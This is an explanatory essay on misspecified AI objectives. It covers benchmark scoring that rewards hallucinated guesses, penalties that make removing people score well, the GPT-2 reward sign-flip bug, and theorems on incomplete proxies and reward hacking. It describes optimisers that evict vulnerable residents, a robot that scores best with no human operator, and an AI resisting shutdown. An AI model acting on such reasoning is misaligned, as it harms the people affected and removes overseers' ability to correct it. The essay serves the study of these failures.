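The same calculation works for a language model deciding whether to answer a question, with saying "I don't know" as the equivalent of staying parked. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, the model breaks even at L right answers for every wrong one. With L = 3, it needs three right answers to offset each wrong one, so answering raises its expected score only if it is more than 75% sure.

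*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule in the other direction, from a confidence threshold to a penalty. If answering should be worthwhile only above a confidence of t, a test should deduct t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, which is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. (The paper mistakenly gives 2 points for t = 0.75.) Some school exams have long deducted points for wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

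Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", which sets L, the penalty for a wrong answer, at zero. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

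They argue that this is one reason models hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. When they asked one model for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Benchmark scores are not the training objective, but developers use them to choose between data, methods and finished models, so a scoring rule that favours guessing can still shape what they release.

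A follow-up study, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the penalty for an error affects which model looks best. The study tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions, first without mentioning any scoring rule and then with the rule included in each question.

| Model | Share correct, no rule stated | Score if errors cost 1 point, no rule stated | Score if errors cost 1 point, rule stated |
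|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

GPT-5 gave a much larger share of correct answers than Claude Opus 4.5. When each error lost 1 point and the questions did not state this rule, Claude scored slightly higher. The figures imply that GPT-5 declined to answer about 7% of the questions and Claude about a third. All four models scored higher when the rule was stated, so they took some account of the penalty, but not enough. When the questions stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" every time.

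To reduce errors, the researchers also had each model answer twice, check whether its answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. When the questions stated no rule, this cut errors but also lowered the share of correct answers for every model, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the technique. When the questions stated the rule, it raised every model's score at every penalty the researchers tried.

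This is good evidence that the scoring rule affects which techniques look worth adopting, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in today's models comes from scoring. Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They proved that, in a simplified setting, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two further explanations: a proof that no language model can be right about every possible input, and the fact that training on human ratings rewards agreement with the rater. Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that hallucination is inevitable, since a model can always abstain.

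No single penalty L suits every question. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift, so they want tests to state the penalty and vary it. They concede, though, that people seldom tell a chatbot how sure it should be.

Current models differ widely in how often they guess. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm's November article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on this test, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Yet at maximum effort it guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

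If each error loses 3 points, a model that guesses as often as GPT-6.2 Astra has to answer about 64% of all questions correctly to outscore one that never answers. A model that guesses as often as Gemini 4 Argon has to answer only 11% correctly.

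## Objectives that count people as a cost

The delivery robot, the self-driving car and the language model all lost points for injuries, crashes or mistakes. An objective can also deduct points for people themselves, as when the robot loses a point for every pedestrian in its way. Whether the optimiser reduces the number of people depends on what else those people add to the score and how many points it would lose by removing them.

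### When removing people raises the score

Suppose an objective loses b points for each person present. Each person also contributes r points, perhaps by doing work that the objective rewards, and removing someone costs c points. Keeping a person changes the score by r − b and removing them changes it by −c, so removal scores higher when:

b > r + c

| Charge b | Contribution r | Removal cost c | Score if kept | Score if removed | Choice |
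|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 2 | −1 | −2 | Keep |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | −5 | −2 | Remove |
| 6 | 5 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | Remove |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 | Keep |

In the top row, each person lowers the score by one point, but the optimiser keeps them because removing them would lower it by two. If a machine takes over most of their work and r falls to 1, the optimiser removes them, even though b hasn't changed. It also removes them if r stays at 5 but a new method of removal lowers the score by only half a point. The effect of the charge b therefore depends on how much people contribute and how much removing them lowers the score, and both can change long after the designers have fixed b.

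Removal here means anything that takes a person out of the count, whether by avoiding them, scaring them off or doing something more drastic. If the objective contains nothing else about people, these options differ only in how they affect its other terms, and the optimiser picks the one with the lowest total cost.

An optimiser can also keep the people it has but add no one, because each newcomer changes the score by r − b, which is −1 in the top row. The population then shrinks as people leave or die.

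Something similar happened to working horses, with feed as the charge and haulage as the contribution. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* quotes a history that says England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after engines had taken over much of their work. There was always a wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but that wage no longer covered the feed. *Learning more from horse employment history* adds that feed was getting cheaper at the time. So b, the feed charge, was falling, and the value of a horse's work must have fallen faster.

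An optimiser will keep people who contribute a lot to its objective, but it won't necessarily treat them well. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses hens as an example. Farms keep hens because nothing else produces eggs as cheaply, but they keep them in miserable conditions because space costs money, and breeders have replaced the old hens with faster layers. In terms of the formula, the farms have lowered b and raised r without any benefit to the hens. The page concludes that an AI would treat people well only if it cared about their welfare directly, at least a little. The example supports that conclusion, but not the forecast about technology in the page's title, because hens are still the best way to get eggs.

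### How a protective total becomes a charge per person

Designers can write an objective of this kind without disliking people. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents who each suffer 0.02 injuries a year on average, or 20 in total. The designers want fewer injuries, so they deduct 300 points for each one. An empty town would lose no points because it would have no injuries. Each resident adds 0.02 × 300 = 6 points to the expected yearly penalty, which is equivalent to a penalty of b = 6 for living there.

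The designers hoped the optimiser would make the town safer, and it may well do so. Suppose it can halve a resident's risk for a penalty of 1 point, or move a resident away for a penalty of 2.

| Option | Resident who contributes 5 | Resident who contributes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | −1 | −5 |
| Halve the risk | 1 | −3 |
| Move the resident away | −2 | −2 |

The same injury penalty leads the optimiser to protect the resident who contributes 5 and move out the one who contributes 1, who might be retired or ill. Designers who watched only how the system treats productive residents would not learn what it does to the others.

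A penalty for complaints works the same way. If each resident makes 0.1 complaints a month and each complaint deducts 60 points, the monthly penalty per resident is again 6 points. The optimiser can lower the total penalty by fixing what people complain about or by reducing the number of residents.

Designers may also penalise a robot each time a human operator overrides it, because good driving needs few overrides. If an operator steps in three times a day and each override loses the robot 2 points, having that operator lowers the robot's score by 6 points a day. The overrides may prevent accidents, but this raises the score only if the objective also counts accidents. If it doesn't, the robot scores best with no operator in the control room.

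### Total, average and counterfactual harm

The town's designers could measure harm differently. Suppose 900 residents each have a 0.01 risk of injury and the other 100 each have a 0.11 risk, which still makes 20 injuries a year.

| Action | Total injuries | Injuries per resident | People made worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 20 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 10 | 0.01 | 0 |
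| Evict the 100 people most at risk | 9 | 0.01 | about 89 |
| Admit 1,000 people with a risk of 0.01 | 30 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Empty the town | 0 | undefined | about 980 |

If the optimiser minimises total injuries, its best option is to empty the town, and evicting the 100 most vulnerable people scores better than making the town safer for everyone. Minimising average injuries per resident removes the gain from evicting people at random, but the optimiser still gains by evicting anyone whose risk is above average. It can also lower the average by admitting newcomers who are at low risk, even though ten more people then get hurt.

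The last column compares what happens to each person with what would have happened to them if the optimiser had changed nothing. It assumes that eviction is worse than staying unhurt but better than an injury, and that nobody gets injured twice. By this measure, emptying the town is the worst action in the table.

Under what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this account into a formula in *Counterfactual harm*. They pick a default action, such as giving no treatment, and define the harm of another action as the expected amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, counting cases where they would have been worse off as zero.

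Their opening example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive, so an objective based on the number of survivors scores them equally. But half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it, so its harm is 0.1, compared with zero for treatment 1.

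Richens and colleagues make an optimiser prefer treatment 1 by subtracting the harm, multiplied by a weight, from the ordinary score. They tried this on a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole, built from clinical trials. A dose slightly below the one with the greatest average effect reduced the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

They also proved that, for any objective that scores only actions and their outcomes, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make the top-scoring action needlessly harmful. An action is needlessly harmful if another would do the person at least as much good on average and less harm. The proof assumes that the person cares about outcomes and that the agent has at least two alternatives to the default. It covers objectives learned from human feedback, even if the people giving the feedback penalise harmful treatments. The proof doesn't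 establish how likely such a change is in practice.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses the measure to let a designer cap how often a decision aid leads an expert into a mistake that the expert would not have made alone. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies the same kind of definition to the harm an AI system believes its decisions cause, and shows that the system's outward behaviour puts bounds on how large that harm could be.

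Counterfactual harm also has gaps. It is zero both for leaving the town alone and for halving everyone's risk, so the objective needs a separate term to reward prevention. It depends on the choice of default. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person under another action, so calculating it requires a causal model or assumptions in place of one. On the usual view, nobody is worse off for never having been born, so an optimiser could let the town die out by preventing births and be counted as harming only the people who had wanted children.

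Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, found a further problem when there are more than two options. They imagine three ways of handling tuberculosis and grade the results from 1, for death, to 6, for a full cure without side effects:

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the other half |
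| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths of patients, 6 for the rest |

Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment. A hospital that switched whenever a new drug helped at least as many patients as it harmed could adopt the strong drug and then the weak one, which fails the same test against no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utilities, which cannot produce such a cycle. If the outcome grades are used as utilities, all three options average 3.5.

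The objection is sound against a measure that counts how many people are worse off, as the last column of the town's table does. It has less force against the formula that Richens and colleagues use, which accounts for how much worse off people are. With one fixed default, that formula also gives every option a single score, so the ranking cannot go in a circle. Comparing expected utilities has a drawback too, because it gives the same score to the treatment that kills a fifth of patients and the one that kills none.

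### Smart's objection to minimising suffering

Philosophers noticed long before AI researchers did that an objective can be best met when no people are left. Karl Popper had proposed replacing the aim of the greatest happiness with the least avoidable suffering for all, a view now known as negative utilitarianism. R. N. Smart replied in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) by imagining a ruler who controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If people live on, some of them will certainly suffer before they die, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and under negative utilitarianism the ruler would have a duty to use it.

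In the head-count formula, r is zero because happiness earns no points, and c is zero because the weapon is painless. Removal then scores higher if any suffering is expected. It can score higher even when the killing is painful. Smart remarks that a lifetime of toothache and illness usually far outweighs the brief pain of a stabbing.

Popper held two other principles, toleration and resistance to tyranny, which the ruler would presumably violate by using the weapon. Smart answers that these principles matter to a negative utilitarian because tyranny leads to misery in the long run, and nobody would be left to suffer that misery once the weapon had been used.

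Smart suggests that ordinary utilitarianism does better, because it counts the happiness that the weapon would destroy. Knutsson (2019) disputes that this makes it safer. Under ordinary utilitarianism, it would be right to kill everyone if they could be replaced with beings whose lives contained slightly more well-being in total. Counting happiness raises r, but it also counts in favour of replacing people with happier beings. Knutsson concludes that Smart's argument gives no reason to prefer ordinary utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism. That seems right as a comparison, but both theories still give an answer that most people would reject.

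Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence making the argument. It fully respects human values, studies the evidence and finds that conscious creatures suffer much more than they realise. It decides that minimising suffering is the higher value, and that non-existence would be best for all future conscious beings. Metzinger presents this as a thought experiment, not a prediction, and accepts that its premise about the balance of suffering may be false. Anti-natalists, who think that coming into existence is bad, generally want people to stop having children but do not want to kill anyone. An optimiser reaches the same policy, keeping everyone and adding no one, when r < b < r + c.

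### Welfare per unit of resource

An objective can count human welfare in full and still treat people as a cost if they use scarce resources that could produce more welfare elsewhere. Suppose that a person gets 10 units of welfare from 100 watts of power, and that a conscious computer program could get 100 units from the same supply. Using the power for the person then results in a net loss of 90 units, even though nothing in the objective penalises humans.

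In philosophy, a "utility monster" is an imaginary being so good at turning resources into pleasure that utilitarianism would give it everything. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemical commentary, warns that conscious AI systems could become real utility monsters, since they might experience "more pleasure per watt" than people. It contends that utilitarians are influential enough at AI companies that they might risk human extinction for the sake of blissful machines. The commentary concedes that the people it names may all oppose extinction. Nobody knows whether AI systems can feel anything.

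The commentary also criticises the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's proposal to give 99.99% of resources to such digital minds and 0.01% to humans. It takes the proposal as a sign of whom utilitarians would choose if they could not have both. The arithmetic supports the narrower claim that an optimiser maximising only total welfare would not set aside the humans' share. If digital minds turn resources into welfare at a constant rate, that share lowers total welfare by at most 0.01%, so even a tiny extra weight on human survival would secure it.

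### A sign error at OpenAI

An objective can also work against people by accident. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI were training GPT-2, a language model that could already write fluent English, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how human labellers compared sets of four continuations and picked the best. A second network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions supplied the reward. The objective also penalised straying too far from the original model's way of writing. The researchers instructed labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive.

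While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues report that the resulting model was optimised for negative text but still wrote natural language. They don't explain how the two reversals produced this result. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage was.

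The researchers were asleep during the training run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggested a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which would have let any labeller stop the run. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the same account and calls the result "maximally bad output".

That phrase overstates what the model wrote, but the incident shows how reversing an objective can steer a model towards a specific target. The labellers had trained the reward network to recognise explicit text so that the model would avoid it. Once the sign changed, the network rewarded the model for producing that text.

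### Staying far from a catastrophic reversal

Two years before the bug, Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, edited by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, had proposed a design principle for this kind of failure. It advises builders of very powerful AI to keep their design far from any other design that would bring about an outcome worse than everyone dying quickly. If a system contains a complete and exact description V of what people value, then a system that pursues −V is only one minus sign away. This is the same danger implied by Marklund and colleagues' expectation that a reversed objective would usually do far worse than an arbitrary one. A blackmailer could also use V to find the most effective threat, which is the outcome that V ranks lowest.

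One apparent remedy for a flipped sign is to add a decoy term, W, that makes the worst possible event something harmless, such as a piece of paper with a particular code written on it. If the sign of the whole objective flips, the system fills the universe with these pieces of paper instead of suffering. Arbital explains why this would probably fail. A capable system could work out that nobody would make such paper unless the system's objective singled it out, and that it could prevent the event by deleting W from the objective of its successors. The designers could instead choose a harmless event that would sometimes happen anyway, and give it a weight small enough that the system spends little effort on preventing it.

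The entry's preferred approach is to leave the dangerous information out. An early system would do limited tasks and avoid any effects on the world that its operators had not approved. It would then have no description of a fate worse than death, so reversing its objective could not point it towards one. This conflicts with the usual practice of writing a protective term by describing the harm and attaching a minus sign. It also rules out building an early system to learn everything that people value. A system could perhaps still learn from examples if the people labelling them gave death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad".

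The principle does not extend to ordinary catastrophes. According to the entry, any AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to one that could destroy it, just as a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is close to one that gives −34. Designers can only try to prevent the errors that would cause such catastrophes. The worst fates are a much smaller set of outcomes, so designers can keep their systems well away from them.

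Readers of the entry objected that a system that treats death and worse fates alike would not help a terminally ill person who begged to die, or avoid the worse of two disasters. They also argued that it may be impossible to learn what people value without learning what they dread, because finding out how much someone values freedom from pain means comparing it with pain.

How much designers should give up for this protection depends on how likely a harmful reversal is. In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum discussion of the OpenAI incident, one participant put the chance below one in a million for a system that learns from scratch under a reversed objective, because such a system would probably fail to learn anything and its developers would switch it off. Another first estimated about 1 in 3,000 and lowered that roughly tenfold during the exchange. These figures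 are guesses, and the participants disagreed about whether such small probabilities are meaningful.

They did say the danger would be greater if a system were already very capable when its developers gave it the reversed goal. GPT-2 was an early, weak example. It had learned to write before it was trained on the faulty reward, so the bug changed its goal without removing the skill to pursue it.

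## Objectives that leave people out

An objective that leaves out harm to people gives that harm a weight of zero. A delivery robot that scores points only for deliveries gains nothing by hurting anyone, but it won't give up a single delivery to keep someone safe. It will drive across a playground if that route allows one more delivery than the alternative.

This indifference turns into harm when people need resources that the optimiser can use for its objective. Suppose a city gives a program £100 million to improve its roads, while a clinic has its own £40 million. The program's objective counts only the roads, but the clinic is fine because the program cannot spend its money. If the city then lets the program divide the whole £140 million, the clinic gets nothing, because every pound could improve a road instead. This happens even though the objective has not changed and has no term that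 penalises spending on clinics.

### A model of incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this competition for resources into a mathematical model. They describe the world by a list of numbers, s = (s₁, s₂, …), with one number for each attribute that people value. Three rules apply:

- People's true utility, U(s), rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.
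- A state of the world is attainable only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C measures the use of resources and also rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute i has a floor, bᵢ, and cannot go below it.

A robot changes the world to raise a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. The proxy rises with each attribute it includes. The robot moves gradually, stays within the resource limit and eventually gets the proxy as high as it can go. These are the model's only assumptions about the robot's path.

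The first theorem in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" is that if the world settles at some state s*, every attribute k that the proxy objective omits ends up at its minimum value bₖ, so s*ₖ = bₖ.

The proof is a short exchange argument. If the world settled while some omitted attribute was still above its floor, lowering that attribute slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy score, because the proxy doesn't include the attribute. Using those resources to raise an attribute that the proxy does include would give an attainable state with a higher proxy score. The robot would therefore not yet have reached the highest score, so the world could not have settled there.

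The computer scientist Stuart Russell had made a similar point informally, in a remark quoted in *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026). He observed that if an objective depends on only some variables, the optimiser will often push the others to extreme values. In the theorem's model, the extreme is the lowest possible value, because everything people value uses up resources.

The theorem does not show that people end up worse off, because the floor might be tolerable or the gains elsewhere might make up for the loss.

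### A content feed that omits well-being

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends posts or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

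Suppose every attribute has a floor of zero and the feed starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or engagement quality but plenty of diversity and well-being. This uses up the whole allowance, since 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100. Suppose also that the optimiser raises revenue and engagement quality by equal amounts, and lowers diversity and well-being by equal amounts.

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True utility |
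|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early changes help everyone. At the start, an extra point of revenue reduces diversity by only about a seventh of a point. At (5, 5, 5, 5), where true utility reaches its maximum of 20, it reduces diversity by a whole point, and at (7, 7, 1, 1) by seven points. The optimiser continues because the proxy leaves out all the attributes that are being reduced. The last step in the table raises the proxy score by 1% and reduces diversity and well-being to zero.

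Designers who checked the feed early on would see the proxy and true utility rise together and might reasonably conclude that the proxy works. Choosing a different pair of attributes would not have helped, because with these floors every pair leads to 14.1 in the end. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found an eventual loss for every pair in their own version of the example.

Marklund and colleagues used a different model and proved a result compatible with the early rise. No matter how little information a proxy can carry about the true objective, some proxy improves on present conditions if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

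### When the loss has no limit

The feed ends only 1.9 points below its starting value, because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be as large as one likes. It links two statements, each of which is true exactly when the other is:

- For every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
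- For every number u, every proxy of the kind described and every omitted attribute k, there is a level B such that, if bₖ is below B, optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or lower.

A set is compact if it includes its edges and doesn't stretch to infinity. Here, this means nobody can keep changing the world in one direction without eventually running out of resources or making things worse than u. Unlimited loss therefore requires floors that are low enough and trade-offs that get worse as the optimiser pushes them.

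An example from Neth has just two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is happiness alone. Each extra point of happiness uses twice as many resources as the one before. Lowering the floor on beauty shows what happens:

| Floor on beauty | Final happiness | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
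| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

When the floor drops from 0 to −10, the optimiser gives up ten points of beauty for 0.07 points of happiness. It would give up any amount of beauty for any gain in happiness.

A low floor can be harmless if the trade-off doesn't worsen as x falls. Neth also considers a limit of x + y ≤ 5, with a true utility of x + 2y and a proxy of y alone. Each point of x that the optimiser gives up always allows one more point of y, which is worth twice as much. Pushing x to its floor is therefore also best under the true objective, however low the floor is.

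Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell capture worsening trade-offs with a quantity they call sensitivity, which is the extra true utility from putting one more unit of resources into an attribute:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In the content feed, an attribute's sensitivity equals 1 ÷ (2sᵢ), so it is 0.5 for an attribute at 1 and about 0.07 at 7. The compactness condition holds if, as each attribute grows, its sensitivity never increases and shrinks towards zero. The proof also requires that U and C are sums of separate terms, one per attribute, and that an extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources.

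### How far the conditions hold in the world

Worsening trade-offs are common. A tenth hospital usually helps a city less than the first, and the last few minutes of a user's attention are harder to win than the first few. The assumption about floors is more doubtful, and Neth criticises it on two grounds.

A floor can protect people. In the example of happiness and beauty, with a floor of zero, optimising happiness alone raises true utility from 4 to 4.25 in a world that starts at (2, 2), but lowers it from 6 to 4.25 in a world that starts at (3, 3). The compactness condition holds in both cases, so a designer cannot use it to tell which one applies.

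The condition also excludes every utility function that has a lowest possible value. If U never goes below some number u, then requiring U(s) ≥ u rules out nothing, and the set has no lower bound. Harm can still be serious when it is limited. The utilities in Neth's example can be compressed into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order. The optimiser still sacrifices all the beauty, but the second theorem no longer applies. The same goes for real attributes that have a minimum. A person's health cannot fall below death, which is the worst outcome for that person even on scales that treat it as a finite loss.

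Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every attainable state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. By the first theorem, optimising the proxy then leaves people worse off than if nobody had optimised anything. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. If the department's papers have some significance now, and no number of worthless papers could make up for losing it, the policy will eventually do harm. To apply this condition, people only need to rank states as better or worse, without putting numbers on them.

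Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but stricter than necessary. The content feed doesn't satisfy it, because a feed with no community well-being could still reach 17.3, above today's 16, by dividing its resources equally among the other three attributes. The feed gets worse anyway, because the optimiser sacrifices diversity too. It is more useful to compare today's state with the best state in which every omitted attribute is at its floor. The feed scores 16 today and would score 14.1 in that state.

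The model also assumes that the omitted attributes compete with those in the proxy, although they often contribute to them. If a less diverse feed bores users and drives them away, cutting diversity reduces revenue and the exchange argument fails. The optimiser then scores higher by keeping some diversity, just as it can score higher by keeping people whose contributions outweigh the penalty for including them. This protection ends if the platform finds a way to hold users' attention without diversity.

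Both theorems describe where optimisation leads in the long run, but not how soon it gets there. A weak optimiser may stop while true utility is still rising, or may not control enough of the world to push anything to its minimum. Researchers have tested this by strengthening the optimiser in steps.

### Including everything with the wrong weights

Designers could try to repair the proxy by adding the missing attributes. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) examined proxies that include every attribute people value, and rise with each, but may trade them off at the wrong rates. They proved that, when the attainable states are bounded, some proxy of this kind leads to a given level of true utility or lower if and only if the trade-off curve contains a point at or below that level.

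Suppose the content feed's designers include all four attributes but give revenue a weight of 100 and the others a weight of 1. The feed ends up at about (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), with a true utility of 10.3. That is worse than the 14.1 it reached when the proxy left out diversity and well-being.

Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant program whose learned objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The program could still buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. Including every attribute does guarantee that the program ends up on the trade-off curve, so it lowers satisfaction only when doing so lets it serve more meals. The theorem shows that very bad proxies of this kind can exist, but not that training is likely to produce one.

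### Updating the objective along the way

Designers usually revise an objective after setting it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extended their model so that a person regularly checks the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or turns it off. These checks alone don't guarantee a benefit. In the worst case, the robot destroys a very large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone can react, so the only sure way to avoid a loss is to turn it off immediately.

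They therefore added several assumptions. The robot is efficient, meaning it reduces an omitted attribute only to put the freed resources into the proxy. The compactness condition holds, and U and C are smooth. As an attribute increases, each extra unit never adds more value than the last (U is concave) and never takes fewer resources (C is convex).

Under these assumptions, the person should choose the attributes with the highest current sensitivities, and the proxy should score them as U would if everything else stayed at its current level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, close enough to the current state, any efficient change that raises this proxy also raises true utility. The person has to choose again before the robot moves too far from that state, so the robot must let people change its proxy and must not change the world faster than they can respond.

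In the content feed, the sensitivities start at 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' original proxy was the right one to start with. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 0.1, so the person turns the optimiser off and keeps a true utility of 20.

The method can also stall before it reaches the best state. Suppose the feed is at (3, 3, 3, 8.5), with a true utility of 17.5, and the proxy can include only two attributes. The first three attributes have equal sensitivities. If the proxy includes two of them, the robot might take resources from the third instead of the fourth, which doesn't help. The theorem no longer guarantees an improvement, though a utility of 20 is attainable. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), a supplement to the paper, proves that the method reaches the best state if the robot also holds every omitted attribute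 fixed and each new proxy includes the most and the least sensitive attributes.

Neth objects that these results require the very measurements whose absence made the proxy necessary. Any attribute might have to enter the proxy at some point, so all of them must be measurable. Calculating a sensitivity also requires knowing how the attribute affects true utility. The objection is strong for attributes that nobody can measure but weaker for those that are merely expensive to measure, because the person needs the sensitivities only at each update. For example, a platform could survey its users' well-being every few months, even though it cannot measure well-being for every post it recommends.

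Neth suggests a less demanding approach of optimising the best available proxy, watching whether life is getting better or worse overall, and stopping if it is getting worse. This doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement. It also fails if the damage appears late, if something unrelated causes or hides the change, or if an AI system resists being turned off.

### When a simpler objective is safe

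All these results assume that the optimiser pushes the proxy to its limit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that would be safe however far the optimiser gets and whatever path it takes. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that:

V₁(π) < V₁(π′) and V₂(π) > V₂(π′)

V₁ and V₂ are the expected total rewards under the two functions. The functions are hackable if switching from some policy to another raises one of these totals and lowers the other. If no such pair of policies exists, they are unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward. A switch that leaves either total unchanged does not make the functions hackable.

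In their example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Three numbers give the rewards for cleaning the rooms, in that order.

| True rewards | Proxy rewards | Hackable? | Choice ranked the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | No | None |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | Yes | Attic, or bedroom and kitchen |
| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | No | None |
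| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | Yes | Attic and bedroom, or kitchen |

Leaving out the kitchen is safe in the first row. A policy with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of the other two rooms, and skipping the kitchen loses at most one point, so the true reward cannot fall. In the second row, the proxy leaves out two rooms, so cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two scores 0, though their true values are 1 and 2 respectively. In the last two rows, ignoring differences in value between rooms is safe or unsafe depending on how large the differences are.

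Skalse and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that details are safe to leave out if all of them together matter less than any single one that remains. This works if the remaining details have equal value, but can fail otherwise. Suppose the true rewards for an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen are 2, 3 and 1.5, and a proxy leaves out the kitchen by scoring them 2, 3 and 0. The kitchen matters less than either of the other rooms, yet the proxy ranks the bedroom above the attic and kitchen together, even though their true rewards are 3 and 3.5. To prevent such reversals when the proxy values the remaining rooms correctly, the omitted rooms must together be worth no more than the smallest gap between two different total proxy scores.

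Harm to people can rarely be left out of an objective safely. Suppose the delivery robot's proxy gives one point per delivery, and the true objective also deducts 25 points per injury. If one policy makes one more delivery than another and injures one more person, it scores one point higher on the proxy but 24 points lower on the true objective, so the two functions are hackable. Leaving injuries out would be safe only if they hardly varied between policies.

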